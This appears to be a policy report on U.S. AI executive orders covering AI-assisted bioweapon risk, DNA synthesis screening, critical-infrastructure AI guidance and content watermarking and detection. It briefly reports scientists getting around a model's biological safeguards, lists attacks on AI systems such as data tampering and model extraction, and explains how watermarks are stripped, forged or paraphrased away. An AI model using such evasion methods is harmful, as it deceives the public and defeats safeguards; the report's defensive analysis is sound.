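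For the other assessment, the Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), a news release from the Academies, announced the results in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. The Academies' committee focused on AI tools trained on biological data and asked what these tools added to existing methods.

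The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that AI's ability to help design a biological weapon depended on how complex the task was. Existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, but the report expected any resulting harm to be local and not to cause an epidemic. The tools were much less useful for making an existing pathogen more dangerous, because the biology is complicated and good data are scarce. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the report identified no dataset that could train one to do so. A weapon maker would also have to produce and test whatever the AI designed, and AI did not necessarily make that work easier.

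Homeland Security and the Academies both thought that AI helped mainly with knowledge and design, and that physical production remained an obstacle. Homeland Security emphasized the danger more, partly because it considered a wider range of AI. The Academies' findings on specialized tools are only weak reassurance about general-purpose models, because an amateur may learn a great deal from a chatbot even if an expert would learn nothing new.

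Evidence on those models has become more worrying since 2024, when NIST could still cite reassuring studies of chatbots. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites later assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models, but it did not assert that they meant any harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

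The Academies' committee had expected its findings to become outdated quickly. It recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which they would make a new assessment whenever certain data or abilities appeared. For example, if researchers clearly linked viruses' genetic sequences to the severity of disease, evaluators would test what AI models could do with that knowledge. The government could then respond to real changes without restricting research based on guesses.

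### Federal data that could train dangerous models

The committee treated data as the best early sign that biological models could gain a new ability, because these models can learn only from what researchers have measured. The federal government pays for many of those measurements and publishes many of the results. By law, agencies must make their data as open as they reasonably can.

Section 4.7 addressed the risk that some federal data might help train a model for harmful purposes. It gave the Chief Data Officer Council, which brings together the officials responsible for agencies' data, 270 days to write initial guidelines for security reviews. The guidelines had to cover data that could aid the development of CBRN weapons or of AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and take appropriate steps. Reviewers had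 to consider whether a dataset that is harmless alone could be dangerous when combined with other available information.

In July 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished every 270-day task, which included the guidelines. The reviews were a much larger job and were due later. If the council finished its guidelines on the last permitted day, agencies had until January 22, 2025 to complete their reviews, two days after Trump revoked the order.

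The two assessments made different recommendations about data. Homeland Security suggested criteria for keeping some sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that could be used to train AI. The National Academies called on agencies to build more high-quality public datasets and treat them as strategic assets, because the same data help researchers develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. An agency could follow both recommendations by withholding a small, well-defined group of datasets and publishing the rest. Choosing which datasets to withhold is hard, because data that explain how a pathogen causes disease are often what a vaccine developer needs.

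### What it means to screen a DNA order

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long molecules whose sequence of chemical "letters", or nucleotides, carries genetic information. A researcher can send a sequence to a synthesis provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop medicines, new materials and ways of recycling waste. Some also own benchtop synthesizers, which let them make it themselves.

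This trade matters for security because a person who wants to misuse a pathogen may no longer need a sample from nature or another laboratory, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). A provider can reduce the danger by screening both the order and the customer. It uses software to compare the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", such as those from pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. It also confirms who the buyer is and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, whether the buyer has a legitimate use for it. Scientists who develop vaccines and tests need such sequences too, so a match is not proof of bad intent.

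Screening suits the problem of AI misuse because it takes place at the point where a design becomes a physical object, so it applies whether the customer used an American chatbot, a foreign one or a model with published weights and no safeguards. The National Academies also considered screening an important checkpoint. But AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening software does not recognize, a concern that the Congressional Research Service attributes to NIST. The Academies therefore called for more research on screening methods, including AI-based ones.

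### Why the order worked through research grants

The government first published screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Many leading providers already screened orders under a common protocol from their association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The health department finalized a revision of the guidance in October 2023, the same month Biden signed the order, but it was still voluntary. A provider that ignored it could save money and attract customers who disliked delays and questions.

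Biden had no general law that let him require every provider of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen. The Congressional Research Service notes that, outside a program covering certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, the United States has no single federal law on biological safety and security with enforceable penalties. But the government funds a large amount of biological research and can attach conditions to the money. Section 4.4(b) therefore directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that followed a framework written by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A provider could still refuse to screen, but it would lose its federally funded customers.

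The order also directed NIST to work with industry on technical standards, and Homeland Security to design stress tests for providers' screening systems and report the results each year.

### The 2024 framework

OSTP released the framework on April 29, 2024, the first working day after its 180-day deadline. Providers had to do the following, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide for companies:

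- sign a public or private statement that they followed the framework, renew it every year, and tell federally funded customers and their funding agencies within 72 hours if they stopped
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- check the identity of every customer, and verify the legitimacy of those ordering sequences of concern
- report suspicious orders to the authorities, such as the FBI
- keep screening records for at least three years
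- protect their systems and their customers' information from intruders

Screening at first applied to sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, and the minimum was to fall to 50 on October 13, 2026. Providers would also have had to try to detect sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. The delay of more than two years gave the industry time to improve its software, since a stricter search produces more matches for staff to examine.

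Under the framework, cloud labs, university facilities and contract research companies counted as providers if they made DNA for others. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers had to verify that buyers were legitimate and track machines that changed hands, according to another guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) did not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who bought DNA without federal life-sciences money, and a provider that sold only to them did not have to screen. It expressed the hope that other research funders would adopt the same rules.

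The framework's other weakness was that providers certified their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that this had allowed dangerous gaps, and called for audits and realistic tests. Mackelprang's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), written for a consortium of biological engineers, also recommended that grantees buy only from providers whose screening had passed an outside assessment. Biden's order had asked for "verifiable" screening, but it also accepted a provider's own statement as a way to show compliance.

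### Fifteen months without a replacement

The funding condition was originally due to take effect in October 2024, but OSTP revised the framework that September and gave researchers until April 2025 to comply. Trump revoked Biden's order before that deadline, but the framework survived, and parts of it took effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

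OSTP missed that deadline, which fell in early August 2025. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to OSTP's director that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Ossoff, 2026). ASPR, part of the federal health department, said on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* only that agencies would revise or replace the old framework. The October 2026 date for screening shorter sequences also passed before a replacement appeared.

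On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, noted in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy was 15 months late. The policy keeps Biden's method of attaching conditions to research funding but no longer relies mainly on providers' own statements.

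| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | The provider's signed statement | Screening through a service that NIST has verified, and a public list of approved suppliers |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturers check buyers | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
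| Record-keeping | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding |

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by acting as an attacker would. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

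The success of the new checks will depend heavily on NIST, whose duties under the policy are subject to available funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed American experts' reactions from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had much to do in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it.

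The policy places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts high-risk experiments, including those that create or modify a dangerous organism from a computer-generated design. It generally doesn't restrict purely computational work unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. Federal policy therefore still applies mainly when someone tries to make what an AI model has designed.

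### Whether Congress will cover everyone

Only Congress can readily extend screening to buyers without federal funding, and it had not done so by mid-November 2026. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, with binding rules from the Commerce Department and testing by NIST. A law would also be harder for a future president to reverse than an executive policy.

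The proposal has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to agree, because those that screen carefully now compete with others that avoid the expense. For AI companies, mandatory screening would add a safeguard outside their own models at little cost to them.

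Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names two obstacles: congressional gridlock and the risk of industry gaining too much influence over the rules. She also expects American requirements to affect foreign suppliers, which would have to meet them to sell to American customers. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

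## What did the order require for critical infrastructure and cyber defense?

Section 4.3 of the order addressed the risk that AI could cause or worsen failures in power grids, banks, hospitals and other essential services, whether or not anyone meant harm. Like much of the order, it began with studies and guidance, but it also directed agencies to start turning the guidance into mandatory rules.

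Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating" effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition covers computer networks as well as physical plants. Federal policy divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, which nine agencies lead.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
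| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industry |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

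A lead agency advises its sector and acts as its daily contact in the government, but does not necessarily regulate it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the work across all 16 sectors.

### The yearly risk assessments

Section 4.3(a)(i) gave the lead agencies and infrastructure regulators 90 days to assess how AI could make each sector more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They also had to consider remedies and repeat the assessment every year. The lead agencies submitted 17 assessments in January 2024, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

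The quality was poor. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), auditors checked all 17 assessments against six steps that they had drawn from federal guidance.

| Step | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify possible risks, including how likely they are | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
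| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and only one assessment considered likelihood. As a result, the assessments were useful lists of dangers but gave the government little help in setting priorities, such as whether to deal first with a rare failure that could flood a town or a common one that delays customers' bills.

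Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data about a new technology. More time alone would probably not have solved the problem, because the DHS template that most of them followed did not include likelihood or the level of risk. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover either.

DHS agreed to fix this by March 31, 2025. In February 2026 it gave a new date of March 31, 2027, according to GAO. The department explained that it had paused Biden's April 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security while the Trump administration reviewed federal policy on the subject.

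### Treasury's report on financial firms

The Treasury Department published its report on AI and cybersecurity in finance on March 27, 2024, a day before the order's deadline. The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) relies on 42 interviews with financial firms, technology suppliers and others. It describes what the interviewees believed about AI, and Treasury cautioned that the report was not an authoritative account of how firms used AI.

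Treasury expected attackers with new AI tools to have the advantage at first. Many industry experts still thought that firms could manage most of the dangers as they manage other computer risks. AI adds one weakness because it depends on training data that an attacker could corrupt.

The report's most useful finding is that large financial institutions are better placed than small ones to use AI against fraud. A large bank can train a fraud detector on its own records, and one large firm estimated that such models had cut its fraud by half. A community bank has too few records to do the same, and financial firms share little data on fraud. Criminals whom the large bank stops are likely to try the small one next, so better AI at one institution can increase losses at another.

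Treasury therefore favored more sharing of fraud data. It also suggested "nutrition labels" for AI products, which would show buyers what data a supplier had used and where it came from. The report imposed no requirements, according to the press release *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024).

### The guidelines for owners and operators

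The order gave DHS 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into security guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run critical infrastructure. DHS announced the guidelines on April 29, 2024, according to SC Media. They draw on the January assessments and group the risks into three categories.

Attacks using AI are attacks that someone plans, automates or enlarges with the help of AI. For example, a criminal could use a language model to write convincing messages that trick a utility's staff into revealing passwords.

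Attacks on AI target a system that the operator already relies on. Hogan Lovells' *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists several forms: tampering with the system's data, designing inputs that evade detection, interrupting the service, and querying a model repeatedly to copy it or recover information about its training data.

Failures of design and implementation can happen without an attacker, so an operator that prepared only for hackers would overlook them. A system may be brittle, working well in familiar conditions and badly in others. For example, a model that learned to forecast electricity demand from mild winters could fail during record cold, when the grid operator needs it most. Staff may also trust a system too much or too little.

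DHS organized its advice for all three kinds around the four functions of NIST's framework. According to ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024), operators should make someone responsible for AI risk, understand how they use AI, find repeatable ways to measure the risks, and act on the most important ones. Under the guidelines, which Duo quotes, operators should also find out where they depend on AI vendors and agree on who handles which protections. That advice matters for a small water company, which can buy an AI system but has little chance of inspecting its model.

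### The step toward mandatory rules

Section 4.3(a)(iv) departed from the order's usual reliance on voluntary guidance. It gave the national security adviser and the director of OMB 240 days from the completion of the guidelines to coordinate work by agencies with authority over infrastructure. These agencies had to "develop and take steps" for the government to mandate the guidelines, "or appropriate portions thereof, through regulatory or other appropriate action". Counting from April 29, the deadline was December 25, 2024, less than four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

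The clause had limited force. An agency could arguably have complied by planning a rule and starting work on it. Agencies could act only where a statute gave them power over the companies concerned. Many of the most important infrastructure regulators, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the main banking regulators, are independent agencies, and Biden only encouraged them to consider mandatory rules.

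Much of the guidance would also have needed rewriting to work as rules. An inspector can check whether a power company has tested an AI system and kept a manual backup, but cannot easily check whether it has a good "culture" of risk management. The words "appropriate portions" let agencies select the parts that were suitable.

A week before the deadline, GAO still described the guidelines as ones that owners and operators "can follow". An agency that began an ordinary rulemaking that December could hardly have finished it before the revocation, although regulators could still adopt parts of the guidelines afterward under their own authority. Biden's April 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security might have offered another route, since it called for minimum requirements for managing risk, but DHS later paused it.

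### The AI Safety and Security Board

Section 4.3(a)(v) required DHS to set up a board of AI experts from companies, universities and government to advise the department and infrastructure operators on security and on responding to incidents involving AI. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory" and allows up to 35 members, with the Secretary of Homeland Security as a nonvoting chair. Because the subject was sensitive, the department exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such bodies to meet in public.

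Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced 22 members of the AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, and the heads of companies that use AI or run infrastructure, such as Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. The AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, civil rights advocates, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle also joined. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* observed that "corporate executives dominate" and noted the absence of Meta, then the leading American publisher of open model weights.

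ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reports that Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, saw a conflict of interest because companies that keep their models closed could profit by advising against open models on safety grounds. Mayorkas answered the general concern by saying that the developers had valuable experience and a great deal of power over how AI developed.

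Thacker's worry applied only to a limited extent, because the board could not restrict open models and the Commerce Department was handling that policy separately. The companies had a more direct conflict of interest in the board's main project, deciding who should be responsible for what when infrastructure uses AI, because developers and cloud providers were helping to write their own duties.

The board and DHS published the resulting framework on November 14, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). It assigned roles to cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. When a hospital runs a developer's model on a third company's servers, each of the three may otherwise assume that another is checking for faults. But the framework only made recommendations, according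 to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). CISA officials also told GAO that the framework covered the impact of possible harms but not their likelihood, the same omission as in the January assessments.

The board lost its members on January 20, 2025, when the acting secretary ended all appointments to the department's advisory committees. Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). He accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss these members without replacements. The department then abolished the board and seven other advisory committees, effective March 7, through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

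### Two trials of AI for cyber defense

The infrastructure provisions dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, but Section 4.3(b) covered its use in cyber defense. Biden said at the signing that he wanted "game-changing cyber protections", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Biden tasks Pentagon to carry out new AI pilot for cyber defense* (2023). The section required the Defense Department to run a pilot project on military and intelligence systems, and DHS to run one on other government systems. Both departments had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in important software and networks, and had to report to the White House within 270 days.

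CISA ran the civilian pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. Its staff compared flaw-detection products that used AI, especially language models, with products that did not. They tested the products during security assessments of federal networks and in a controlled environment, and considered only AI products available by the end of 2023.

The results were modest. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, AI worked best as an addition to existing tools. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and might bring negligible improvement, and some behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to correct. The agency's fact sheet gives no detection rates or number of flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI products and existing tools differed in performance. The pilot tested detection, although the order had also asked for help with repairs.

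The Defense Department used a tool called Panoptic Junction, which Army Cyber Command had started developing before the order. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*, the tool first combines a network's security records with intelligence about current threats to work out which dangers matter most for that network. It then searches the network's activity logs for signs of those dangers. One of its two main tests involved "living off the land", in which intruders use a system's own legitimate tools to avoid notice, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had done.

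Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who led Army Cyber Command, said that the prototype detected malicious traffic effectively and that anything it missed was either harmless or a failed attack. In November 2024 the tool moved into a 12-month trial with US Cyber Command, partly to reduce false alarms, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. Barrett's account is encouraging, but she led the organization that developed the tool and gave no figures. Panoptic Junction mainly looks for intruders rather than the software flaws that let them in.

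CISA's cautious findings described the products of 2023, and AI has since become much better at this work. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that by July 2026 the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to examine the source code of federal software and that the model had found multiple flaws.

### Trump's infrastructure measures of June 2026

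Trump returned to the subject in *Executive Order 14409*, signed on June 2, 2026. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military, intelligence and civilian government systems. DHS also had to make it easier for state and local authorities and infrastructure operators to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Trump's examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of small institutions Treasury had worried about in 2024.

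The two presidents differed most in what they asked of private operators. Biden wanted guidelines on all three kinds of AI risk and first steps toward making those guidelines mandatory. Trump's section 2 concentrates on cyberattacks and does not address AI systems that fail on their own. It allows binding directives to civilian federal agencies but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The main new institution is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which Treasury had to form with CISA and the National Security Agency. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. AI tools can now find flaws faster than organizations can fix them, and several tools may report the same flaw. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates, and passes confirmed flaws to software makers and operators, most urgent first, according to the law firm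 Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

This initiative goes beyond Biden's pilots because it covers repairing flaws across the economy as well as detecting them in government systems. How well it works is harder to judge because, at the launch, the White House did not disclose which companies were taking part, which AI models they used or how officials ranked the flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven ‘Gold Eagle’ Vulnerability Coordination Initiative*.

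Companies also need to know that sharing a flaw will not expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers such protection, but when Wiley Rein wrote in early September, the law was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The firm advised companies unsure of their protection to ask lawyers about alternatives, such as the contract terms for joining Gold Eagle.

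## How were people to tell AI-made content from real content?

AI can deceive people, for example with a faked photograph of a disaster or a cloned voice asking for money. In section 2 of the order, Biden promised "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms" so that Americans could tell when AI had generated something. Provenance is the record of where content came from and how people or programs have changed it.

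Section 4.5 was much narrower than this promise. As printed in the Federal Register, it called for a report on the available techniques, then guidance on using them, then rules for labeling the government's own content. It did not require any company to watermark or label anything. The drafters gave "strengthening public confidence" in official material as their reason for starting there. If agencies reliably signed their videos and announcements, people could verify the real ones even though forgers would never label their fakes.

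### A timetable that outlasted the order

Each step in section 4.5 started the clock for the next one.

| Step | Latest date if the first report was on time | What agencies delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department report on techniques, 240 days after the order | June 26, 2024 | Public draft on April 29, 2024; final public version on November 20, 2024 |
| Commerce Department guidance, 180 days after the report | December 23, 2024 | No separate guidance on NIST's list of its work in January 2025 |
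| OMB rules on labeling for agencies, 180 days after the guidance | June 21, 2025 | None before the revocation |

Nobody outside the government could easily tell whether the first step was late, because the order asked the Secretary of Commerce to send the report to OMB and the national security adviser, not to publish it. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* described the agency's work as a contribution to that report. On July 11, 2024, ML Strategies' *Federal Agencies Continue to Take Action on AI Pursuant to AI EO* noted that the final version was due but not public. Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) treats the November publication as fulfilling the task. If so, the guidance was due on May 19, 2025 and OMB's rules on November 15. Even counting from the report's original deadline, OMB's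 rules, the only step that would have bound agencies, were due months after Trump revoked the order.

NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the November document the agency's "first synthetic content guidance report", so NIST may have meant it to cover part of the second step too.

OMB tried a faster route through government purchasing. In its October 2024 memorandum M-24-18, it told agencies to require a watermark or similar mark on AI-made images, audio and video that people could not readily recognize as such, according to *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors*. Agencies had until March 23, 2025, also after the revocation, to start using some of the memorandum's contract terms, according to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024). The White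 House (2025) announced revised purchasing rules in April, and AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* now lists the 2024 memorandum as defunct.

### Signed records of origin

The main product of section 4.5 was therefore a survey of techniques, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as AI 100-4. One technique it covers is signed metadata. Metadata is descriptive information attached to a file, such as when and where a camera took a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so it proves little by itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification for making it harder to fake:

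1. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code derived from the file and its metadata. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
2. The program uses a secret key to create a digital signature for that hash.
3. The viewer's software uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits the file.
4. The software also checks a certificate, in which a trusted organization confirms whose key it is.

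If someone later crops the picture, the editing program can add its own signed entry, so the file contains a history of its changes.

This check reliably detects tampering, but it cannot verify that the metadata is true. For example, a camera might sign a picture that its built-in AI has already altered. Many social media platforms also strip metadata from uploaded files, partly to protect users' privacy. A signed record of time and place could endanger a witness who photographs police abuse. Text loses its metadata when someone copies a paragraph into another document.

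A platform could recover a lost record by looking up the picture in an online repository. The lookup would need a "perceptual" hash, which stays similar when someone crops or compresses the picture. No such repositories existed on a wide scale in 2024. NIST also found that evaluations of C2PA consisted mainly of the group's own study of possible harms, which did not measure the system's benefits.

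### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. An image stores each pixel's brightness as a number, usually from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference between 200 and 201, so a simple watermark can hide a message in the last binary digit of chosen pixels. But compressing or resizing the image can scramble those digits.

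Sturdier methods spread a faint pattern across the whole image or recording. Some adjust the balance between broad shapes and fine detail in an image, or between pitches in a sound. Others place the pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from. Repeating a short message many times helps it survive editing but leaves less room for information. A stronger pattern also survives editing better, but it is easier to see or hear.

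A well-spread watermark usually remains readable after ordinary edits, but deliberate attacks are much more likely to remove it. Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then cleaning up the result can remove any watermark that keeps the image close to an unmarked original. Watermarks built in from the start may resist this better, though some of those have been removed too. Audio watermarks have held up well against the kinds of distortion their designers trained them on, but much less well against others.

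People can also forge watermarks. A politician's supporters could add a false AI watermark to a genuine but embarrassing photograph to try to discredit it. In the experiments NIST cites, forged watermarks reduced the performance of image watermark detectors by about 5 to 20 percent.

Published models are harder still to cover, because the watermark usually comes from separate software that users can switch off.

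### Watermarks in text

In text, developers hide the watermark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good options. In one well-known method, a secret rule uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the model slightly favors green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

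Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who doesn't know the rule will choose about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, with a typical variation (standard deviation) of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A watermarked text of 200 tokens might contain 140 green tokens, which is 40 more than expected, or over five and a half standard deviations. Chance would produce such a result less than once in ten million texts. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same 70 percent share would mean 14 green tokens. Chance produces at least that many about once in 17 texts, so the result would be almost useless as evidence.

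Editing weakens the signal in a similar way. If paraphrasing leaves the pattern intact in only half of the 200 positions, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 120. A human writer would reach 120 by chance about once in 350 texts. A school that used 120 as its cutoff for 3,500 honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten students.

In experiments, watermark detection also depended on the length of the text. Repeated paraphrasing by another AI model reduced detection to 20 percent for passages of about 225 words. In more practical tests, paraphrasing had only a slight effect beyond about 400 words. Watermarks also fail where the model has no real choice of words, as in the answer to "1 + 1 =". Forgers can imitate watermarks too. In one experiment, detectors attributed 80 percent of an attacker's texts to a model that had not written them.

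### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors look for traces that AI leaves unintentionally, such as shadows that do not match the light, missing breaths in a voice, or unusually predictable wording. They are the only option when the creator has not marked the content, but their accuracy varies greatly. On a test with equal numbers of real and AI-made items, random guessing would be right about half the time.

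| Content | Accuracy reported by NIST |
|---|---|
| Images, including from generators not used in training | 50–62 percent in a 2022 study; 61–70 percent in a 2023 study |
| Video | 62–99 percent in a 2023 survey |
| Audio | 50 percent to well above 90 percent, as of September 2024 |

These figures are for older generators, and the image tests suggest that the best results may not hold for newer ones. Detectors work best on content from generators they were trained on, but a person checking a suspicious picture rarely knows where it came from. Compression and resizing also make detection harder.

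Text detectors did little better than chance on short passages. Given about 750 words, they could rate an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human text about 90 percent of the time, and the best still did so about 80 percent of the time after paraphrasing. Detectors were more likely to mistake human writing for AI if the author was not a native English speaker. People were not reliable judges either. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users identified AI answers correctly 61 to 100 percent of the time, but other studies of text, images and sound found that people did about as well as chance.

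An average accuracy figure can hide the harm from false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 AI essays and 45 honest ones, so a third of the accused students will be innocent. Some researchers therefore prefer to report how many fakes a detector catches when they limit false alarms to a very low rate, such as 0.01 percent.

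### Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

Section 4.5 also required the Commerce Department to report on ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The order again asked for information rather than imposing a ban. Labels offer victims little protection here, because a fake intimate image can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake.

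NIST instead described filters at several stages. Developers can remove child sexual abuse images from training data, refuse certain requests, and block harmful pictures before the user sees them. None of these is enough alone. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used image collection, tried to remove harmful material, but researchers still found real abuse images in it. A model trained without such images may still produce them by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Testing for this is legally risky because generating such an image could be a crime, even when a company does it to check its safeguards.

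Once someone has confirmed that an image is abusive, platforms can share its hash instead of the image itself and block further copies. This works better for child abuse material than for intimate images of adults, because software cannot detect whether an adult consented. Adult victims therefore usually have to report the images.

Congress later addressed intimate images in the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic ones made with any AI tool. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. But victims must find the images before they can request removal, and much of the harm may already have happened by then.

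### Whether labels help

Even an accurate label may not have the intended effect. In one experiment that NIST cites, information about provenance lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the information was incomplete or marked as false, people also trusted honest media less than if they had seen no information. Since platforms often strip or damage provenance records, an incomplete labeling system could reduce trust in real journalism.

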